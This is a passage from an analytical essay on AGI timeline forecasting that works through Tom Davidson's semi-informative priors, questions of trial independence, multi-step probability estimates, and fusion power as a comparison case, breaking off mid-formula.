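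The start date has a fairly small effect on the forecast. One could start counting in 2000 instead of 1956, because around then a very large project could first afford computers that matched the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP per second. The later start raises the 2020 forecast from 4.2% to 4.8% when N is 300, and from 8.9% to 12% when N is 100.

One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would reduce the forecast to about 0.2%, but technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 add up to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast for N = 300 is about 3%.

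### Four reference classes for the first-trial probability

Davidson uses four groups of comparable cases to estimate the first-trial probability, and calls all of the resulting arguments fairly weak.

The most relevant group is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successful cases, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, this record suggests about a 50% chance of success within 50 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/50. But the list leaves out projects that failed, so a more cautious estimate is a 25% chance of AGI within a century, or 1/300. As a lower bound, Davidson argues that a well-funded field should be given at least a 3% chance of achieving a central aim within a century, or 1/3000.

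Considering another group of technologies helps avoid applying this argument too generously. Suppose researchers in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies as important as AGI, and had already been trying for a century. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, each technology would have about a 5% chance of success in the next decade, so the expected number of successes would be about 0.5. Davidson considers this the highest reasonable expectation for a decade, and so takes 1/100 as an upper bound. Allowing only 0.25 expected successes would lower the bound to 1/300.

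Davidson derives another upper bound from history. He assumes that two past developments transformed work and society as deeply as AGI would, and that the chance of such a development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper bound of 1/130, because AGI is less likely to arrive in a given year than transformative technology of any kind. But two cases are very few, and Davidson notes that there may be no true precedent.

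Mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. Davidson gives this estimate the least weight, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

Together these suggest a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. Davidson thinks someone could reasonably disagree with the estimate for each group by a factor of three or more.

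### Counting researchers

If each calendar year is one trial, 1960, when a few people worked on AI, counts as much as 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson's first alternative is to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI.

The percentage comes from a common economic model of research, in which L researchers improve a technology whose level is A:

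dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and φ describes how much earlier progress makes new progress easier. Historically, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while technology has advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate, which implies that φ is below 1. Solving the equation then shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. Each 1% increase in R therefore improves the technology by the same percentage each time. If each such improvement is equally likely to produce AGI, it makes sense to treat it as one trial.

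To set the first-trial probability, Davidson assumes that the estimate of 1/300 a year applies to a field growing by about 4.3% a year, as the number of researchers in the United States did from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades to 2019. At that rate, a field goes through about 2.5 times as many 1% increases each year, so a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in a field growing by 4.3%.

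By 2020 the field had accumulated the equivalent of 160 ordinary years of failure, and it would add another 40 by 2036 if there was still no success. The formula gives a 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, chance of success by 2036, twice the forecast from counting calendar years. If growth has stayed at 11%, the chance of success by 2036 is 5% as of the end of 2026.

### Counting compute

Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. A tenfold increase contains 231 such trials, and a year of fivefold growth contains 162. The rule needs its own first-trial probability, which Davidson sets in two ways.

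The first compares compute with research. Davidson uses a study of image classifiers, which Cotra also relied on, in which efficiency rose 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half doublings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

The comparison converts compute into ordinary years. Total researcher-years double in 16.5 years at 4.3% growth, so five doublings of compute are equivalent to 16.5 years and a tenfold increase to about 11.

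Davidson starts the count from the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest run had risen by 6.7, to the $4.6 million that the language model GPT-3 cost. The total of 17.7 orders is worth about 193 ordinary years of failure. For the years to 2036, Davidson assumes that the price falls by two more orders of magnitude and that spending reaches either $100 million or $100 billion. This adds 3.3 or 6.3 orders, worth 36 or 69 ordinary years:

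36/(299 + 193 + 36) = 7%

69/(299 + 193 + 69) = 12%

Davidson's report also uses the heading "$100 million" for the results of the higher case, but this is a mistake. The surrounding text uses $100 billion, and only that figure reproduces the report's results.

The second way of setting the first-trial probability uses the biological quantities behind Cotra's forecast. A "lifetime" version gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a run uses 10^24 FLOP, the figure behind Cotra's lifetime anchor before the adjustment for inefficient learning. An "evolution" version puts the 50% point at 10^41 FLOP and starts counting trials only at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized model for two weeks, on the theory that developers would need at least that long to find and fix its faults.

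The evolution version gives a higher forecast than the lifetime version, despite its lower first-trial probability, because it starts later. By 2020, only 2.5 orders of magnitude had failed in the evolution version, compared with almost 18 in the lifetime version.

Davidson's 50% for the evolution version is deliberately cautious compared with Cotra's 90%. The formula also handles such end-points badly because its tail is so long. To put 90% of the probability between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, it would have to put half of the total probability in the first 2.2 orders of magnitude. Davidson therefore adds a log-uniform prior, which spreads 80% of the probability evenly over those 20 orders of magnitude and leaves 20% above them.

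Averaging all four versions and both levels of spending gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, almost four times the calendar-year forecast.

### Why fast growth raises the forecast

Faster growth in compute means more trials in each future year, but also more trials that have already failed, which limits how much the forecast rises. If trials had always come twice as fast as in the calendar-year example, and continued to, the 2020 forecast would rise from 4.2% to 7.0%, less than double. The forecast could not exceed 16/80, or 20%, the value from the time-invariant rule, however fast the trials came.

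A forecast can rise above that limit only if growth speeds up. From 1956 to 2020, the compute used in the largest training run grew by an average of 0.28 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson's scenario with $100 billion of spending implies growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until 2036, which raises the limit to 26%.

### The compute rule in 2026

Growth since 2020 has been much faster than in either of Davidson's scenarios. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year, and puts growth in training cost at 3.5-fold a year. Training GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This figure is in the middle of the range estimated earlier from the number of its chips.

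In Davidson's scenario with $100 million of spending, the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5×10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came close to this in 2025, and Astra passed it in 2026. Spending has also passed $100 million. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates from Epoch AI's data that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. If the current trend continues, the largest run will reach the compute of the $100 billion scenario, about 6.5×10^29 FLOP, around the end of 2030.

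Under the compute rule, the trials that the lower scenario spread over 16 years took place in about six, and all of them failed. With a largest run of 10^27 FLOP, the failed trials cover 21.2 orders of magnitude of compute instead of 17.7, equivalent to 232 ordinary years instead of 193.

The forecast for 2036 then depends on future growth. Fivefold growth cannot last the whole decade, because a single run in 2036 would cost on the order of $100 trillion if costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year. In a more realistic case, the current trend lasts until 2030, when a run would cost tens of billions of dollars, and spending then stays flat. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

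Even if spending stayed flat, compute would keep growing as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, compute would grow by 1.7 orders of magnitude by 2036 if spending stopped growing now, and by 3.8 in the realistic case. The table compares both cases with Davidson's results from 2020.

| Version of the compute rule | From 2020, spending reaches $100 million | From 2020, spending reaches $100 billion | From 2026, spending flat from now | From 2026, current growth to 2030, then flat spending |
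|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with research | 7% | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Lifetime | 9% | 16% | 4% | 9% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% | 6% | 13% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% | 9% | 20% |
| Average | 11% | 20% | 6% | 12% |

In the realistic case, the average for the ten years from 2026 is close to Davidson's for the 16 years from 2020 with $100 million of spending. Compute now grows so fast that ten years contain slightly more trials than those 16 did, which offsets the extra failures.

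The accumulated failures still limit the forecast. With a start date of 1956 and one virtual success, the realistic case cannot exceed 3.8/(21.2 + 3.8), or 15%, whatever the first-trial probability. The evolution and log-uniform versions can approach or exceed that figure only because they exclude everything before 10^21 FLOP.

All of these figures use physical compute. Davidson's framework accounts for better algorithms only through a separate count of researchers, so no single rule reflects a year in which compute and algorithms both advance quickly. Davidson suggests a trial definition that combines the two but does not develop it.

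### Combining the rules

Davidson's final forecast is a weighted average of the rules, with some weight on the possibility that nobody will ever build AGI.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
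| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also moves most of the start dates to 2000 or later and assumes that spending on the largest run reaches $100 billion, rather than the $1 billion assumed in the central case.

The weights are initial because the failures then change them, as with any mixture of hypotheses. Davidson at first thought updating them was optional, then found that skipping it leads to contradictions. For example, a button might either make a sound on half of all presses or never make one, with even odds between the two. Someone who never updates those odds gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, and so gives three presses a 58% chance of at least one. But they also believe there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of at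 least one sound cannot be more than 50%.

Reweighting has a modest effect in the central case, where the failures up to 2020 raise the weight on impossibility from 10% to about 13%. The effect is much stronger for an optimist who starts with 20% on impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/10 a year. Their weight on impossibility reaches 67% by 2020, and their chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, less than the 7.9% they would get by starting from 1/50. Davidson considers such a large shift implausible and treats it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

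The combined forecast is much later than Cotra's, which had a median of 2052. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) reports a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median after 2100. The same summary lists Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but he used 1/300, and the 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as a trial.

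Davidson also calculated the central forecast for the case where AGI had not arrived by 2025, and got a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Repeating the calculation for no AGI by the end of 2026, with the central weights and the realistic growth in compute, gives about 5%. If spending on the largest run stops growing now, the result is just under 4%. The 5% figure is slightly higher than Davidson's, despite covering one year less, because compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed in the central case.

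### How much the first-trial probability decides

One objection is that the forecast depends largely on the first-trial probability, which nobody can measure. Across Davidson's preferred range for that probability, the calendar-year forecast made in 2020 runs from 1.5% to 8.9%. The failures so far do little to narrow the range. Seventy failures in a row had a 59% chance if the first-trial probability was 1/100 and a 93% chance if it was 1/1000, so they favour the lower value by only 1.6 to 1.

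Critics might also worry that the framework would give a fair chance to absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that such events call for different inputs, because no serious field is pursuing them, people have been failing at them for much longer, and they are more likely to be impossible. This is reasonable, but it means that the forecast depends more on the forecaster's judgement about the inputs than on the formula.

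Davidson largely accepts this and calls the first-trial probability the most important input and highly uncertain. The defence is that every forecast of this kind needs such a number. Even Laplace's rule sets it, at 1/2 by symmetry, whereas several weak comparisons with real projects at least rule out extreme values.

Davidson also uses the objection against people who think AGI is very unlikely soon because researchers have tried for so long. Someone who gave it a 1% chance by 2036 could not justify this by the failures alone. They would also need a reason to have believed in 1956, before the first failure, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

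This reply works against an argument based only on past failures, but it does not show that 1/300 is better than 1/100 or 1/1000. The reference classes are also too coarse to distinguish between similar targets, as Davidson acknowledges. They would support nearly the same first-trial probability under OpenAI's definition of AGI as under the forecasters' definition. Yet in 2026, whether a trial has already succeeded could depend on which definition is used.

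## Whether successive attempts are independent

Davidson's rules treat 70 years of AI research, or 21 orders of magnitude of compute, as a long series of separate chances to succeed. If most of the failures had the same cause, or if each attempt built on the one before, counting each failure separately could give the wrong answer.

### What the trial models assume

Two events are independent if learning the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. A forecaster who thought trials were independent would learn nothing from failure, and would give year 71 the same chance of success as year 1. The trial models assume only conditional independence, which means that if we knew the true chance of success, p, earlier outcomes would give no further information about later ones. But the forecaster does not know p, so earlier outcomes do change the forecast for later trials. Suppose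 p is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Any single trial then has a 90% chance of failing. If the trials were independent, two would both fail 81% of the time, but the actual probability is the average of 0.99² and 0.81², which is 81.8%. One failure makes the 19% value less likely, which lowers the chance of success on the next trial from 10% to 9.1%. After 20 failures, that chance is 1.3%.

How much a failure lowers the estimated chance of success depends on how strongly the prior correlates the trials. With a beta prior, the correlation between any two trials is 1/(v + f + 1), where v and f are the numbers of virtual successes and failures. The correlation is 1/3 for Laplace's rule but only 1/301 for Davidson's central prior, which has one virtual success and 299 virtual failures, so 70 failures lower Davidson's estimated yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370.

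Statisticians call a series of trials exchangeable if reordering the outcomes would not change their joint probability. For AI research by calendar year, this would mean that a breakthrough in 1957 was as likely, judged in advance, as one in 2026. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who considers an endless series of yes-or-no trials exchangeable must reason as if the trials were independent given some unknown, constant chance of success. A forecaster can therefore test the assumption by asking whether reordering the outcomes would change the probability they assign.

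Successive calendar years are clearly not independent attempts, because researchers in 1957 had almost no compute. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in compute helps, but the forecaster must still believe that a 1% increase on a 1950s computer was as likely to produce AGI as a 1% increase on GPT-6 Astra's training run.

### A hundred failed runs of the same size

Suppose a hundred developers each train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and none succeeds. The forecaster's conclusion should depend on why a run might fail.

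If there is a sharp compute requirement, truncation applies, and 99 more failures after the first add no information. In the running example, with its median requirement of 10^28 FLOP, the chance that a run of 10^26 FLOP would succeed is 9.8% after one failure and still 9.8% after a hundred. Truncation suits uncertainty about how far a known training method must be scaled up, because if every developer trains a similar network on similar text, the hundredth run mostly repeats the first.

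If each run has the same unknown chance of success, each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. With one virtual success, a hundred failures reduce an initial estimate of 1/100 to 1/200. This assumption suits a search among many different ideas, any of which might work. A run counts as a new trial only if it tests a new idea, so a hundred copies of one design count as a single trial.

If the yearly rate of success depends on compute, as in Epoch AI's Poisson model, the evidence is how long developers have worked at each scale without success. With Epoch AI's exponent of 0.3, the rate roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so a year without success at 10^26 FLOP counts as much as two years at 10^25 or four at 10^24. The hundred runs count as one year of evidence if they all happen within a year, but as ten if they are spread over a decade. This fits the view that researchers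 need time to find a working method and that more compute lets more methods work.

All three kinds of uncertainty apply to AI. Because the leading developers use similar methods, assuming a sharp requirement seems best for runs of the same size within a year or two of each other. Over a decade, methods change enough that new attempts at an old scale provide real evidence.

### Failures with a common cause

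Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the current approach to AI cannot produce AGI at all. If it can, each trial has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others. Twenty trials then fail. A workable approach would fail that often with a probability of 0.95^20, or 36%, while an unworkable one would be certain to. The probability that the approach cannot work is now:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.36) = 41%

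| Failures so far | Approach cannot work | Next trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 29% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 41% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 76% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.1% |

A forecaster who ignored the common cause and gave every trial an independent 4% chance of success would put the chance of at least one success in the next 20 trials at 56%, both before and after the failures. The correct figures are 51% before and 38% after. The error grows with the number of trials. Over the first hundred, the independent calculation gives a 98% chance of at least one success, although there is a 20% chance that no number of trials would be enough.

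The calculation also depends on how many of the attempts are independent. Suppose the 20 trials came from four generations of models, and the five developers in each generation used the same recipe, so they would succeed or fail together. Then there have been only four independent trials, and the probability that the approach cannot work rises to just 23%.

This doubt concerns one approach, so a new approach can partly reset the forecast. How much depends on what was wrong with the old one. Suppose half of the original 20% came from an obstacle that would also stop the new approach, such as a lack of data about some essential skill. After the 20 failures, the probability of that shared obstacle is 21%, and this probability applies to the new approach too.

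### Learning between attempts

Developers also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In an example with the same 20% chance that the approach cannot work, the first trial of a workable approach has a 1% chance of success, the second 2%, the third 3%, and so on. The forecaster's estimate of the next trial's chance of success starts at 0.8% and climbs to 8.5% after 14 failures, because the developers improve faster than doubt about the approach grows. Further failures then increase the doubt faster than the developers improve, so the estimate falls to 6.2% after 20 failures and 0.7% after 30.

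This is the same rise and fall as in a lognormal prior over years. The order of the trials also matters a great deal here, because the fourteenth is much more likely to succeed than the first. The trials are therefore not exchangeable, and no single unknown p can describe them.

Davidson acknowledges a related weakness in the rules that count researchers. These rules treat growth in the field only as more trials, but people may be joining because earlier research went well. If so, the number of trials is itself evidence about the chance of success.

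### Several steps instead of one

AGI may need several breakthroughs, in which case the first year of research had almost no chance of producing it. Davidson models this by splitting AGI into independent tasks, or "conjuncts", each with its own first-trial probability. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N for each task, the chance of finishing all k tasks within n years is:

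(n / (N − 1 + n))^k

A single task with N = 300 has a 25% chance of being complete within a century. If there are instead two tasks with N = 100, each has a 50% chance, so the chance that both are complete is also about 25%. Davidson keeps this 25% fixed while changing the number of tasks, so only the shape of the forecast changes. The table adds the same calculation for the end of 2026.

| Number of tasks | AGI in the first year | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2026 |
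|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | About 0 | 6.9% | 4.5% |

More tasks raise the forecast because they move probability out of the early years, which have already passed. The added work doesn't also lower the forecast, since the fixed 25% already accounts for the difficulty of AGI. The model uses only the fact that at least one task is unfinished, so 99 of the 100 tasks may already be done.

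In a variant, researchers must complete the tasks in order and can finish at most one per trial. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success stays below the single-task model's for about 50 years and then rises above it. After that, the two differ by no more than about a factor of two.

The forecast changes much more if we know how many tasks remain. Davidson gives an example with Laplace's prior for each task and 64 years of failure on every unfinished one:

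| Unfinished tasks at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

The 0.8% would be the same if researchers had started with a thousand tasks and already finished 997. Most people would take 997 successes as a sign that the last three were probably manageable, but if the tasks are modeled as independent, those successes don't affect the forecast. If a single breakthrough would complete all three, they amount to one task, and the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20%. Nobody knows how the remaining tasks are related, and the forecast varies by a factor of about 25 depending on the answer.

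### Does the assumption need to be true?

Davidson does not believe that AI research is literally a series of trials with a constant chance of success. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to modeling it that way when they reviewed the report. Davidson's main answer, in an appendix, is that the forecast does not depend on treating research as a series of trials.

Any trial model implies a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will take. With one virtual success, the probability that success comes on trial n, judged before the first trial, is approximately:

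β / (β + n)², where β = N − 1

A forecaster could adopt this curve directly, without mentioning trials, and would then need to show only that its shape is reasonable. Davidson argues that switching to another reasonable curve would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster kept the same views about how difficult AGI initially seemed, what past failures show and how fast inputs grow.

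A useful check is to replace the unknown chance of success with a known one, so that failures don't change the estimate. With a yearly chance of 1/300, the probability of success by 2036, as forecast in 2020, rises only from 4.2% to 5.2%. With a yearly chance of 1/100, it rises from 8.9% to 15%, which is less than double.

A harder check uses distributions that the trial model cannot produce. Each distribution below starts with a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research, as Davidson's central prior does, and is then updated on the failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020.

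| Distribution over years from 1956 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's, first-trial probability 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 6.2% | 28% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 7.7% | 49% |
| Normal, standard deviation 25 years | 5.4% | 86% |

Davidson's claim holds for 2036, but by 2100 the forecasts differ by almost a factor of five. Davidson would reject the normal distribution because its hazard keeps rising. The lognormals are harder to dismiss, and one of them gives more than 2.5 times Davidson's figure for 2100.

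The result for 2036 also depends on giving the distributions the same probability for the first century, which ends only 20 years after 2036. If they instead share Davidson's median of 299 years, the lognormal with σ = 0.5 gives a 0.3% chance of AGI by 2036, about a thirteenth of Davidson's figure. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar criticism in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020). If the true distribution is concentrated in the middle but the model's falls steadily from the start, the errors are likely to be worst at low percentiles, such as an 8% chance by 2036. Hanson would therefore trust such a simple model more for medians.

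Another academic reviewer worried about events that change the chance of success for many trials at once. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Each breakthrough would also require new inputs for the model. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out such "unknown unknowns" and described its results as one perspective among several.

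Assuming identical trials therefore does little harm to a forecast for the next decade or so, provided the forecaster has a good reason for the total probability they assign to roughly that period. The forecaster cannot derive that probability from the assumption, which becomes a serious weakness over longer periods.

### When was the first trial?

A commenter in a forum discussion of Davidson's method objects that "first trial" has no clear meaning, so assigning it a probability is meaningless too. The commenter gives the example of the light bulb, which the ancient Greeks could not have made with any amount of effort. Early in the nineteenth century, Humphry Davy could make a wire glow, but not cheaply or for long. Dozens of working designs followed before Thomas Edison's commercial success around 1880. This history has no obvious point at which to start counting trials, and the chance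 of success was certainly not constant.

Another commenter replies that Edison's search did resemble a series of trials. His team tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and could have tried carbonised cotton first or thousandth. Both commenters are right, but on different timescales, because the filament tests were nearly exchangeable only while the electricity supply, the vacuum pumps and the goal were already in place. Over a century, those conditions changed, and they mattered more than the number of attempts.

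Davidson's formula makes the objection less damaging. With one virtual success, its forecasts depend only on the sum of N and n. A forecaster who began at 1/300 in 1956 and has seen 70 failures will make the same forecasts as one who begins at 1/370 today. The forecaster can choose today's chance directly and avoid having to define the first trial. But then the failures since 1956 are no longer a separate argument for that choice, and the forecaster needs some other reason to prefer 1/370 to 1/100.

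### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Independence also matters for forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several necessary steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. To meet the essay's target, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and already be in use on a large scale, so a superhuman but expensive system would not count.

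| Step by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause too long a delay | 90% |
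| Wars do not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Depressions do not prevent it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The first five steps alone have a joint probability of 1.1%. The lowest probability for any single step, 16%, comes largely from an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times the 10^15 used in Cotra's forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also think that current hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve by at most about two within 15 years.

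The chance of A and B is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A, so conditional probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps are not independent. But people find it hard to estimate the later probabilities correctly, because they have to imagine a world in which every earlier step has succeeded.

Suppose AI progress has a 20% chance of being fast and is otherwise slow. Each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow, for a weighted average of 42%. Multiplying five 42% chances together gives 1.3%, but the true chance that all five steps succeed is 12%, almost entirely from the case where progress is fast. Once four steps have succeeded, progress is probably fast, and the fifth has an 87% chance. A forecaster multiplying the steps' chances together needs that 87% for the fifth step, not the 42% average.

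Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism. They admit that almost any product of ten probabilities will be low, and say that they adjusted for the earlier steps. For instance, they think that in a world on its way to AGI, chip factories would be built much faster, but the risks of war and regulation would be higher. For the product to reach 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 79%, and theirs is 58%.

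Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection on the essay's forum page, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. Christiano argued that many of the steps are not necessary, because a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a sufficiently capable AI could do useful work with today's robots. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean. Requiring each quantity to be above its own mean gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2.

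Sanders replied that the essay multiplies conditional probabilities, and that critics had misread some of the steps. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. Christiano answered that conditional probabilities do not help if the steps can offset each other, and that a war is a source of delay to add to the rest of the schedule.

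Christiano's argument is stronger. Conditional probabilities account for correlation between steps, but they don't make a helpful condition necessary. As Christiano acknowledged, the essay's 16% estimate partly avoids this problem by weighing a range of possible software needs against a range of hardware costs. But the essay then treats robots and chip production as separate hurdles, although both depend on how good the software is. Christiano also doubted the brain estimate itself. By that estimate, matching human vision should take millions of times more compute than anyone had used, yet AI already equalled people on a range of visual tasks.

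### The ten steps since 2023

Some evidence is already available, 17 years before the deadline. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists Epoch AI data showing that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. This is encouraging for the step on chips and power, though the figure includes better chips as well as more of them.

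Forecasters' opinions have been less steady. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasters grew more sceptical about early AGI in the second half of 2025, then sharply reversed in early 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the team behind the AI Futures Model, reports slightly shorter timelines than before. One of that model's main milestones is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Reaching that milestone requires much less capability than automating nearly all work cheaply.

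OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI concerns mainly the first two steps. If both were now certain and the other eight numbers stayed the same, the total would rise only from 0.4% to 1.7%. But Sanders's replies imply that the other numbers should change too. Sanders said slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI existed today, and that wars and other shocks matter less when AGI arrives with years to spare.

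If early success with the software raises the chance of success to 50% for running costs, 80% for robots, and 70% for chips and power, and halves the risk from each of the five possible derailments, the overall probability becomes 18%. These revised numbers are illustrative, but a forecaster who updated the first two steps and left the other eight alone would miss most of the change.

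## Fusion power and space launch as comparisons

Forecasters do not know how much compute AGI requires, and they disagree about what counts as an attempt to build it. Fusion power avoids the first difficulty because physicists can calculate the conditions that the fuel must reach, and space launch avoids the second because anyone can count rocket launches. Both fields also have a long record of dated forecasts. Davidson grouped ambitious technologies to estimate a first-trial probability, but looking at single cases can show why a forecast failed.

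### The Lawson criterion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse most easily, but only at temperatures so high that the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In 1955, John Lawson calculated how hot and dense this plasma must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for a reactor to be useful.

The calculation balances the power entering the plasma against the power leaving it. In the version that Wurzel and Hsu (2021) give in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, a steady plasma satisfies:

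outside heating + heating from fusion = radiation + 3nTV/τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature and V the volume. The confinement time, τ, measures how slowly the plasma loses heat by conduction. Only a fifth of the fusion energy heats the plasma, because neutrons carry away the rest.

Fusion power and radiation grow with the square of the density, while the last term grows linearly. Q, the gain, is the ratio of fusion power to the outside heating that the plasma absorbs. For a given Q, dividing every term by n² leaves a condition on the temperature and the product nτ, called the Lawson criterion. At ignition, Q is infinite because fusion alone keeps the plasma hot.

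Multiplying nτ by the temperature gives the triple product, which researchers use to track progress. Physicists measure the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million °C. The triple product needed is lowest at 14 keV, where a gain of 1 requires 4.6×10^20 keV·s/m³ and ignition requires 2.9×10^21. Below 4.3 keV, ignition is impossible at any density because the plasma radiates more energy than fusion adds.

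A high triple product is not enough for a gain of 1. A longer confinement time can make up for a lower density, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, passed a triple product of 10^21, about twice the minimum for a gain of 1, but its temperature was only 2.6 keV. A compute requirement has a similar weakness, since a run with enough FLOP could still fail because of poor data or the wrong training method.

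### How close experiments have come

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the results of experiments since the 1950s. Most of the leading machines are tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Further increase needed for ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (not a tokamak) | 9.0×10^14 | 3 million-fold |
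| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0×10^16 | 145,000-fold |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4×10^19 | 120-fold |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2×10^20 | 24-fold |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1×10^20 | 4.8-fold |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9×10^20 | 3.7-fold |

From 1969 to 1995, the tokamak record grew about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. Someone who extrapolated that trend in 1995 would have expected the record to reach the ignition value by about 1998, but TFTR still held the record in 2025. The next large steps on the list are projected for 2027, by a private machine called SPARC, and 2039, by the international reactor ITER.

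The first experiment to release more fusion energy than it received used lasers instead of a tokamak. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires lasers at a metal enclosure, which produces X-rays that compress a pellet of fuel. On December 5, 2022, the fusion energy was 1.5 times the laser energy. By April 2025, eight shots had exceeded a ratio of 1, and the highest ratio was 4.13. The highest ratio for a tokamak is still JET's 0.64, from 1997.

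Beyond ignition, the triple product no longer tracks progress at NIF. It falls in the best shots because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore switched to measuring the gain directly.

### From breakeven to affordable electricity

NIF's result in 2022 was scientific breakeven, which compares the fusion energy with the energy delivered to the target. A power plant must also make up for losses in producing the heating beams and in turning heat into electricity. Using the formula in Wurzel and Hsu's earlier paper, the electricity a plant sends to the grid, divided by the electricity it uses to run the reactor, is:

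(efficiency of generating electricity) × (efficiency of heating) × (Q + 1) − 1

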